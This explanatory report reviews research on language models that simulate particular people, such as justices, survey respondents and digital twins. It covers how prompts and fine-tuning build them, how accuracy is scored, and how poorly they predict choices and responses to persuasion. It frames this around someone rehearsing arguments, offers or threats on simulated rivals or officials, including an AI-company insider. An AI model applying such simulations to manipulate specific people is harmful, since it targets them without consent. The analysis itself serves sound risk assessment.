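# Simulating specific people and institutions with language models to rehearse influence strategies

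## How does a language model simulate a particular person, and how is the result scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. If its input describes a person, the estimates shift towards what that person would plausibly say. Since about 2022, researchers have used this effect to imitate survey respondents, customers, legislators and judges. A simulated person is a language model set up to answer as one real individual would. A rehearsal is a trial of an approach on the simulation before it is used on the real person or institution.

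Lawyers already rehearse this way. In November 2025 Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, argued before the US Supreme Court for businesses challenging President Trump's tariffs, and the court ruled 6–3 for the challengers. In a later TED talk, Katyal credited a custom system from Harvey, which makes language models for lawyers, with part of his preparation. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reports him saying that the system used 25 years of Supreme Court papers and predicted some of the justices' questions "almost verbatim". Other lawyers were sceptical. Mitu Gulati, a law professor who studies the court, found it hard to imagine that oral argument had changed anybody's vote. Greil (2026), a law professor at the University of Texas, asked what exactly the system had predicted and how Katyal had trained it.

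Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested the idea more systematically on 62 cases the court heard in the first half of 2024. They gave a model the facts, the legal question, the transcript up to a certain point and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked for that justice's words. In the simplest version, they told the model only which justice to play. Another version added a short profile of the justice's philosophy and political leaning, and the most elaborate let the model look up past votes and search the case files before answering. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues the real justices raised, though the best covered only 41% of them in full. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues note in *Facts & Fictions* (2026) that the simulators almost never asked hypothetical questions. The simulators were also far too sycophantic,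 meaning they tended to agree with or yield to whoever was speaking to them. When an advocate switched to arguing for the other side, the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time.

A simulator can seem realistic to human readers without accurately predicting what a justice would say. When asked which of two remarks was more realistic, readers preferred four of the simulators to the transcripts of the actual justices, partly because real justices spend some of their time on routine matters.

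The same technique would work outside a courtroom. A Supreme Court advocate argues in public, on a fixed question, against an opponent who has also rehearsed. Someone trying to take control of a company or a government agency faces none of those limits. They could simulate a rival, each board member, or the official who has to sign a decision, and try out arguments, offers and threats until one seemed to work, without the target ever hearing the ones that failed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) warned in *Out of One, Many*, an early paper on simulated survey respondents, that such models could help people target groups for manipulation and fraud. An insider at an AI company might go further by using models that nobody outside the company can use. How realistic this is depends first on how closely a simulated person matches the real one, which researchers can measure.

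### Building a simulated person

The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulates 1,052 US adults using Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, with no other components added. The researchers collected text about each person, such as an interview transcript, and put it in the prompt, the text a model reads before it writes anything. They used tags to separate different kinds of material. They then instructed the model that it was simulating a specific real respondent and should "answer each survey question exactly as this person would". The prompt ended with up to four questions and their permitted answers, and the model had to answer each question with one of those answers, word for word. The researchers scored the simulation by comparing the model's answers with what the person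 really said.

The model can use the material to answer a question in at least two ways. Sometimes the material contains the answer, perhaps in a remark about something else. At other times the model has to infer it. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relies on what it has learned about people in general.

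A fair test has to keep the answers out of the prompt, because otherwise a high score might show only that the model can look them up. Park and colleagues removed each question from the survey material before asking the model to predict its answer, and for personality tests they removed every question about the same trait. They also checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions as a result.

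*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model it is the "Digital Twin" of a specific human and should treat the data about that person "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". "Digital twin" is the usual term for a simulated person built from extensive data about a specific individual. Some builders have the model reply in free text instead of giving a number. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one such method, from the firm PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, in which a second step turns the reply into a rating by measuring how close it is to a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability of their own repeated answers.

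These choices are themselves a source of error. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic information to supply, and how to sample answers from the scale. A researcher with a thousand real respondents can check which settings work best, but someone simulating a single official usually has little data to check them against.

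### What goes into the prompt

The cheapest input is a handful of demographic facts. A demographic simulation uses only such things as age, sex, education and party, often phrased in the first person, as in "Politically, I am a strong Republican". Park and colleagues used five attributes. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a set of 19 studies on digital twins, used 14 for their demographic comparison. Two people with the same facts get the same description, whatever else separates them. Still, one fact can do a lot of work when the aim is to describe a group. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly,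 and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

Park and colleagues asked participants to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, and these paragraphs predicted survey answers no better than demographics did. One participant wrote about liking sports, nature, travel and new restaurants, which is vivid but gives little information about the person's views on taxation or the courts.

Past survey answers are closer to what a survey simulation has to predict. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, each based on one person's answers to more than 500 questions (about 128,000 characters of text). Most of the questions came from personality tests, and others covered cognitive ability, economic preferences and common biases in judgement.

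Long interviews collect information that questionnaires don't cover. Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the participant's life story, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The sessions took around two hours and yielded about 6,500 words from each participant, who was paid $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. Interviews and survey answers both improved predictions of further survey answers, but not of choices in games played for money.

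*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which used an existing panel survey, found that adding information about each person improved accuracy with diminishing returns, and that the raw record of past answers worked better than a written summary. Evidence on summaries is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that condensing interviews loses very little accuracy, while condensing survey histories loses more. It suggests that organisation matters as well as quantity, and sorts each person's answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests searching a person's past answers for those that resemble the new question and putting them in the prompt.

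All these inputs came from people who cooperated. A rival or a regulator will not sit down for a two-hour interview with someone planning to influence them, so a simulation of them must rely on the public record of speeches, votes, written opinions and press interviews. Zhang and colleagues' simulated justices relied on this kind of material, and *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) applies persona prompts to elected legislators. A prominent person's record can be enormous, but it consists of what they chose to say to an audience, often with the help of staff, and may reveal little about how they respond to a private offer.

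Simulations of famous people are harder to assess because the model has probably already read about them. Greil makes this point about Katyal's system. If its main insight was that the Chief Justice is an "institutionalist", it is unclear whether that came from the court papers or from legal commentators, who say so all the time.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The prompting methods described so far change only the input to the base model, which is the language model before any information about the person is added. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

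Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the same questions it would be tested on. They then had it predict the responses of participants left out of the training. This gave the best results of any method on survey questions, but in the economic games the model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training examples.

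Prompting requires some text about one person and ordinary access to a model, while fine-tuning requires many worked examples and either downloadable weights or a provider that offers training as a service. A national survey provides such examples because hundreds of other people have answered the same questions, but no comparable dataset shows how finance ministers react to a particular threat. A builder could instead fine-tune on the target's own speeches or opinions, but this would probably teach the model the target's style and stated positions more than their reactions. Katyal's word "trained" could refer to prompting, fine-tuning, or a system that searches a large archive.

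### Where the method came from

Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea of simulating survey respondents with backstories, using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a major US survey, they wrote a first-person backstory covering race, sex, age, ideology, party and a few other facts. They recorded how likely the model was to complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

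The reasoning behind it is statistical. Write V for a person's vote and B for their backstory. A model that has learned from the internet has seen an unrepresentative mix of people, so its overall estimate of the vote, P(V), will be off. But it may still have learned P(V | B), the way people with a given backstory tend to vote. A researcher can then take the true mix of backstories, P(B), from a representative survey and calculate

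P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all the backstories. Simulated and reported votes agreed for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. Among strong partisans the figure was 97% in all three years, which is less impressive than it sounds, since the backstory gave the person's party. Among pure independents in 2020 it was 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues made no claim about individuals, and wrote that their results did not imply that the model could simulate a specific person. Newer models have not removed the problems at group level either: *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still differ meaningfully from human ones.

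Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built individuals, though invented ones. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each running on a language model and each starting from a one-paragraph biography. The difficulty was continuity. A model that knew only the time of day and a character's background would send him to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. The solution had three parts:

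- Memory. Each character has a running log, in plain English, of everything it does and sees. The log soon grows too long for the prompt, so the program gives every entry a score and passes on only the top ones. The score adds up recency (which fades with each hour since the entry was last used), importance (the model's own rating from 1 to 10) and relevance to the current situation, after putting all of them on a scale from 0 to 1.
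- Reflection. Two or three times a day, once enough important events have piled up, the model draws general conclusions from recent entries, such as that a student is devoted to his research. These go into the log too.
- Planning. The model sketches a day in broad strokes and then breaks it down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, revising the plan when something happens.

The system's only instruction about the event was that one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and five of them turned up. To evaluate the system, 100 people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The characters were not based on real people, so the answers could not be checked for accuracy. The paper proposed that users could rehearse difficult conversations, and it recommended keeping logs to reduce the risk of tailored persuasion.

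Some of these steps have since become optional. The first version of the 1,052-person study, which used the older model GPT-4o, added reflections to each interview. The current version leaves them out and prompts the model with the whole transcript and a question.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose five people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The table shows their answers, their answers when asked again two weeks later, and the output of three simulations. All the numbers are invented.

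| | Real answer | Same person, two weeks later | Simulation: 5 for everyone | Simulation: right order, too low | Simulation: partly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Bilal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Esther | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Exact match** | | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
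| **Correlation across people** | | 0.81 | none | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Exact match is the share of answers that the simulation gets exactly right. It suits questions whose options have no natural order, such as religion, but when options are ordered, a near miss scores the same as a large error.

Accuracy, in the sense used in the table, gives credit for being close:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

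The error is the distance between the simulated and real answers, and the range here is 7 − 1 = 6. For Carla, the partly tailored simulation predicts 6 and her real answer is 5, so it scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Peng and colleagues use this formula, while Park and colleagues use exact match for most survey questions. Both call the result accuracy, but percentages from the two studies cannot be compared.

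Correlation across people measures how well the simulation separates higher scorers from lower scorers on one question. The simulation that gives everyone a 5 has no spread in its answers, so its correlation can't be calculated. Its accuracy is still 0.87, because most people answer near the middle of the scale. The simulation that is always two points too low ranks people perfectly, but its accuracy is only 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 that random picks would average.

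A simulation can be good at ranking people by their support for a proposal but poor at estimating how strongly each person supports it, or the reverse, so the score that matters depends on the use. Finding which of five directors is most open to a proposal requires only an accurate ranking, but predicting whether a particular director will vote for it also requires an accurate estimate of that director's support.

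Peng and colleagues note that the 1,052-person study originally calculated its correlations across questions for each person, while theirs run across people for each question. The first method produces higher correlations because some questions draw high answers from almost everyone and others draw low ones. A simulation that gives only the typical answer to each question will therefore correlate well with any given person's answers, even if it uses no information about that person.

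These scores need to be compared with what guessing would achieve. On the outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. The base model, with no information about anyone, reached 0.734, and the full digital twins reached 0.748. For exact match, the natural comparison is the most-common-answer baseline, which predicts that everyone gives the most frequent answer. In the table that answer is 5, so the simulation that gives everyone a 5 is the baseline, and the partly tailored simulation does not beat it on exact match. On the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, random guessing got 35% right and the most common answer got 59.3%. Demographic simulations did only slightly better, at 60.4%.

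Retest agreement, or how often people give the same answer when asked again, is at the other end of the scale. People change their minds, misread questions and choose carelessly between two options that seem about right. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. A simulation that matched 75% of their original answers would therefore do very well, and the room for improvement over the most common answer is about 20 percentage points, not 40.

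Retest agreement, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked twice, is a useful benchmark, but a simulation can exceed it. If someone randomly picks one of two options 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of their answers will match only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a simulation that always predicts the usual choice will be right 90% of the time. The benchmark is normally unavailable for real targets of influence, such as cabinet ministers, because they can't be made to answer the same questionnaire twice.

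Some reports divide a simulation's score by retest agreement. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the first version of the 1,052-person study, says the simulations replicated people's survey responses 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. The share of answers the simulations got right was lower than 85%, because people did not always repeat their own answers. Using figures from the study's current version, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75% by the same calculation (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

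## How well do simulations predict what a particular person will say or do?

The 85% figure comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the first version of the study of 1,052 US adults by Park, Zou and colleagues. Its interview-based simulations correctly predicted 68.85% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The 85% is the first percentage divided by the second. In the November 2026 version, Park and colleagues report the percentages without dividing them.

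### Answers to survey questions

The table puts the 2026 results on three scales. "Combined" means that the prompt contained both the interview and the person's other survey answers.

| | Answers predicted correctly | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from most common answer to retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
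| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Combined | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Combined, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column uses the same calculation as the 85% figure, and every score in it is at least 75%. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved: almost none for demographics, half for interviews, two thirds for the combined data and almost four fifths for fine-tuning.

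Information about the person mattered more than the choice of model. On the same 150 questions, GPT-4o got 56.2% right from demographics and 65.6% from interviews. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5 raised each figure by about four points, while using interviews instead of demographics raised accuracy by about nine points with either model. The interview doesn't have to be long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

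Interviews helped most with facts. They contained the answers to 32% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 2% of those about political attitudes and votes and 1% of those about social and moral issues. Past survey answers, which included the person's answers to neighbouring questions on the same topic, were better at predicting attitudes, probably because attitude questions resemble one another.

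Ordinary statistical methods can do as well as simulations if enough other people have already answered the question. The researchers trained a standard prediction method, gradient-boosted decision trees, on about 840 participants' answers to each question. It got 72.6% right, matching the combined simulations. With 200 participants' answers, it got 69.8% right. A language model can be used without any of these answers, even on a question that no survey has asked.

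Whether 72.8% accuracy is good enough depends on the type of question and how the predictions are used. The combined simulations were right on 83.8% of yes-or-no questions, not far below the retest agreement of 88.4%. On questions with ordered options, such as degrees of support, they were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% on retest. Someone planning an approach will often need several predictions to be right at the same time. If errors were independent, three predictions that each had a 72.8% chance of being right would all be right only 39% of the time.

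Rerunning the simulation doesn't reveal which predictions are wrong. When asked the same questions again, the combined simulations repeated 95% of their answers, compared with 80% for the people they represented. A planner who got the same reply in every rehearsal might treat it as certain, even though about one in four such replies is wrong.

### Answers to new questions

The General Social Survey has asked many of its core questions for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes a lot about how Americans answer them. Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They built digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset covering more than 2,000 Americans, and invited the same people back for new studies. The 1,784 who took part answered questions about topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and whether they would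 share a news article. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and had each person's twin, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answer the same questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (base model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full data, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

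Adding the full data to the demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose more, to 0.20, but that is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation among people.

One question asked how much people felt they lacked control. Full data raised the correlation for this question from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking people from low to high, but for most people the twins' answers were about as far from the real ones as before. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins may help a little to identify who is more receptive to a policy, but that they barely improve on the base model at predicting whether a given person will agree with it.

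Correlations also varied by subject. They were higher for outcomes related to conflict, helping others and personality, and lower for political questions and questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. The twins tended to give the respectable answer. Predicting how an official would respond to political pressure or an improper offer would involve both difficulties.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

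Part of the difference is whether the correlations are calculated across questions or across people. The 2026 version of the Park study reports both for some measures. For scores on five personality traits, the interview simulations had a correlation of 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. The within-person correlation is higher partly because many people share the same pattern, such as being more agreeable than neurotic.

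Yet 0.56 is still far above 0.20. The rest of the difference most likely comes from how closely the information in the prompt matched the question. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from interviews about people's lives and views, often together with answers to other questions about social attitudes. Peng and colleagues mostly used personality tests to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations.

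Peng and colleagues checked how well their data could predict answers by training a statistical model on real participants' answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation between the model's predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers given to the twins contained few clues about these outcomes, at least of a kind that either the twins or the statistical model could find.

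The two studies also used different models, but that probably matters less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of them beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232 with its randomness turned off. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, which might do somewhat better. But in the Park study, even the older GPT-4o gained about nine points from interviews, so a weak model cannot fully explain why rich data failed to raise accuracy in the Peng study.

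Four of the Park study's authors have a commercial interest in simulations of human behaviour. Three cofounded Simile, a company that develops them, and the fourth holds equity in it. The original design and data collection took place before the company was founded, but the 2026 revisions came afterwards.

A Dutch test falls between the two. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* used a panel that questions the same households year after year. It built simulated people from answers given before 2023 and had them predict the same respondents' later answers to a different set of questionnaires. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. Background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a profile plus the most relevant past answers raised it to 53.1%. The best result from any of the three models tested was 53.6%.

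In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that a small set of relevant answers predicted personality nearly as well as everything they had on a person, while demographics alone did worse. Rehearsals are usually meant to predict how someone would react to an offer or argument they have not met before, so the results on new questions are more relevant.

### Simulated people are too ordinary

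Peng and colleagues sort their twins' errors into five distortions: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias (some groups are predicted better than others), ideological biases and hyper-rationality. Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their simulations and found that rich data reduced most of these errors without removing them.

Insufficient individuation means that a simulation stays too close to what the model would answer for anybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the base model's by 0.175 on average, and from those of the people they represented by 0.252. One result is variance compression, in which simulated answers differ less from one another than real people's do. The twins varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Zhang and Ma found a related pattern in every task on which they compared several models. The higher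 a person's real answer was, the more the twin tended to underestimate it relative to other people's.

Park and colleagues got a better result with more relevant data. Their simulations using combined data agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. Their demographic simulations agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. The spread of answers was 70% of the human spread with demographics and 87% with combined data. When the combined simulations differed from the generic answer, they matched the person in 67% of cases, so most of these differences were informative.

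Stereotyping is a more specific error, in which the simulation answers as a typical member of the person's demographic group. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, twins with full data were about twice as close to demographics-only twins as to the real people. Park and colleagues found the strongest stereotyping in simulations based on a short self-description, which agreed with the demographic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 60%. Simulations based on interviews alone or surveys alone still leaned slightly towards the stereotype. Only those based on both agreed more with the person, by 3.6 percentage points.

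Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. Attitudes had an average correlation with ideology of 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in demographic simulations and 0.38 in combined ones. Because simulations tend to smooth away exceptions, they could hide the issue on which a legislator disagrees with their own party, even when that is what the user hopes to find. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, also reports that AI estimates of public opinion understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

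Stereotypes can affect simulated choices that have no obvious connection to a person's group, where a user would not think to check for them. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday situations in which simulated people of different races, gender identities or political views chose differently. Very conservative characters tended to prefer offline options, such as a paper census form, and non-binary characters repeatedly chose whatever offered more privacy. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases and did not compare them with real people's choices, so the collection can't show how common the problem is or whether real people differ in the same ways.

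The evidence for ideological bias is more mixed. Peng and colleagues' twins expressed more trust in other people than the humans did. They were also more favourable to technology, for example accepting hiring algorithms more readily and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean towards either party, whichever information they used. Their combined simulations expressed somewhat more trust in people than the participants did, but their interview-only simulations expressed less. A general correction is difficult because the direction of the error can change with the contents of the prompt.

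### Simulated people know and reason too well

Rich data reduced hyper-rationality less than any other distortion. Simulated people are hyper-rational when they choose more logically than the real people, or know more. In tests by Peng and colleagues, digital twins showed perfect knowledge on factual questions that their human counterparts often got wrong. The twins also failed to reproduce some well-known biases in how people choose, such as the tendency to prefer a compromise between two extremes.

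Zhang and Ma used Twin-2K-500 to test this with several newer models. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity usually give estimates closer to that number. When asked for the number of African countries, three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases. When asked about a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but with five of the models, only between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins did.

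The size of the problem depends on the model. Zhang and Ma looked for 16 effects, and most models reproduced between five and seven of them, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Reproducing an effect also doesn't prove that a simulation has captured how people think. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly preferred the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

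These errors matter for a rehearsal because people often misremember, misunderstand or overlook what someone tells them. A simulated official who notices every detail of a proposal may object to things the real official would miss, or accept a sound argument the real official would not understand.

### Choices made for money

Surveys record what people say, so Park and colleagues also had the participants play five short games for real money to measure what they do. In the dictator game, each person divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In the trust game, the first player could send some of $3 to a second player, who received triple the amount sent and could return part of it. This game counts as two of the five, one for each role. In the public goods game, four people each had $4 and could put some of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. The last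 game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

Richer data did not make the simulations more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.29 for combined ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and random guessing gave 0.39. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 from one session to the next. A planner with a two-hour interview and a full set of survey answers would therefore have done no better than one who knew only how people usually play.

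Ranking people was nearly as hard. Within each game, the correlation across people between simulated and actual choices averaged 0.11 for the combined simulations and 0.04 for the demographic ones. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44, so part of the difficulty is that people don't play consistently, but the simulations still failed to capture most of what was stable about them.

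No interview transcript stated how the person would play, and an automated check found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people profess, but not whether people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among relatively selfish people than among those who were already generous. A relatively selfish person's public conduct would therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a private offer.

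The simulations also misjudged people in a consistent direction:

| | Participants | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 68% | 54% | 52% |
| Share put into the common pot | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 98% | 70% |

When given no personal information, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half the money, put half into the pot and always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, rich data moved the simulations away from this default and removed most of the error, but it hardly moved them in the other two games.

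"Hyper-rationality" describes only part of the simulations' error. Each dollar put in the common pot returned 50 cents to the person who contributed it, so players earned more by keeping their money, and the simulations kept too much. In the trust game, however, second players returned an average of 47% of the tripled amount, so first players got back about $1.41 for each dollar they sent. The simulations sent less than people did, which would reduce their earnings. That error looks more like the model staying at its default of one half than being too rational.

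Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model's predictions were nearly identical and made people look too generous instead. It sent 90% of the money in the trust game and put 90% into the common pot.

Games with stakes of a few dollars support only limited conclusions. A director voting on a takeover has far more to lose, has time to think and can ask a lawyer. But the games are the clearest evidence in either study of how people act when their own interests are at stake, and many attempts at influence work by changing those interests.

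### Who is harder to predict?

Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suspect that the base model learned from text in which some groups are better represented than others.

In the Park study, rich data narrowed several of these differences. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that were easiest and hardest to predict.

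| Grouping | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation | Same people, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The last column suggests that much of the remaining gap arises because some groups answer less consistently than others. People without a high school degree and those with household incomes under $10,000 were the hardest to predict, but they also changed their own answers most over two weeks. Differences between men and women were close to zero. By race, interviews alone widened the gap from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6, about the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency.

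The two studies differ on how predictable political moderates are. In the Park study, moderates were the hardest ideological group for the combined simulations to predict, whereas Peng and colleagues found them easier to predict than people at the extremes. The difference may be due to scoring, because a measure that gives credit for near misses, unlike one that requires an exact match, favours people who choose the middle of the scale. A cautious prediction is never far from their answers.

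The accuracy of simulations may depend less on people's demographic group than on how they answer. In the Dutch panel, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* reports similar accuracy across sex, age and type of household. Accuracy varied much more with the answers themselves, and was highest when most people agreed and lowest for questions with varied answers and people with rare patterns of answers. Simulations also did better on yes-or-no questions than on those with many answer options.

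Simulations tend to be least reliable when the answer isn't obvious, which is when a planner is most likely to need one. People who run governments or large companies are also unusual almost by definition, although no study here tested whether they answer questions in unusual ways.

Events can change a person's answers too. Zhang and Ma studied this using repeated surveys of the same people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They added the date, a description of the pandemic at that time or a list of recent events to the prompt. The models generally recognised this information, but the accuracy of their predictions changed little. A simulation of a minister might likewise mention yesterday's scandal without adjusting its predictions enough.

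### From volunteers to a target who has not cooperated

These results all come from people who agreed to take part. Participants in the Park study talked about their health, debts, political views and experiences with the police, and some described depression or arrests in the family. The researchers had told them how the material would be used and allowed them to withdraw it later. The results also leave out people who lost interest. Of those the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, only 72% completed the second.

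Someone who wants to influence a rival does not have this. The closest comparison in the study is with simulations based on short self-descriptions, which predicted 59.7% of survey answers correctly, almost the same as guessing the most common answer each time. An official biography is also a short, favourable account of a person, so a simulation based on one alone would probably do little better.

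A public figure may leave much more than a biography. The result for shortened interviews suggests that even a modest amount of candid talk helps a lot, and some politicians and executives have given many hours of interviews. Votes and written decisions could substitute for past survey answers, at least on the issues they cover. A simulation might predict a public figure's answers to questions close to that record as well as the volunteers' simulations predicted theirs. The tests on new questions and the money games are better guides to how the person would respond to a private offer on a new subject, and simulations did worse on both.

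The planner would also have no reliable way to tell how accurate a particular simulation was. Even among the volunteers, accuracy varied from person to person. In the first version of the Park study, it averaged 69% with a standard deviation of six points, so 63% and 75% were both within the normal range. The researchers could tell which simulations were more accurate because they had everyone's real answers.

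Private records might partly replace an interview. Park and colleagues propose adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves, and cite earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, made with their consent. A planner would need the target's consent or data that most outsiders could not lawfully obtain.

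## Do simulated people respond to persuasion as real people do?

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used surveys and games to test whether simulations could reproduce a person's answers or choices. A rehearsal has to predict how a particular argument would change an answer, and a simulation can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose an official and a simulation of the official both rate a proposal 3 out of 7. If any well-written paragraph raises the simulation's rating to 6 while the official's stays at 3, the simulation's accurate starting point doesn't help in choosing between paragraphs.

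Write Y(0) for the answer a person would give without hearing an argument and Y(1) for the answer they would give after hearing it. The effect of the argument on that person is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

A user can see how a simulated person answers with and without an argument by running the same prompt both ways. That isn't possible with a real person, who can't unhear the argument. Asking people before and after helps, but Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks anyway, so the argument may not be what caused a shift in one person's answer. Researchers usually get round this by randomly choosing who hears the argument and comparing the two groups' average answers, so there is much more evidence about average effects than about effects on individuals.

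### Average effects

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, ran the best-known test. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to the same material. They predicted each effect by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, which equalled or beat that of human forecasters.

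The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with slightly different totals of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling published results. But the predicted effects were consistently too large, around twice the real size according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The correlation could still be high because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

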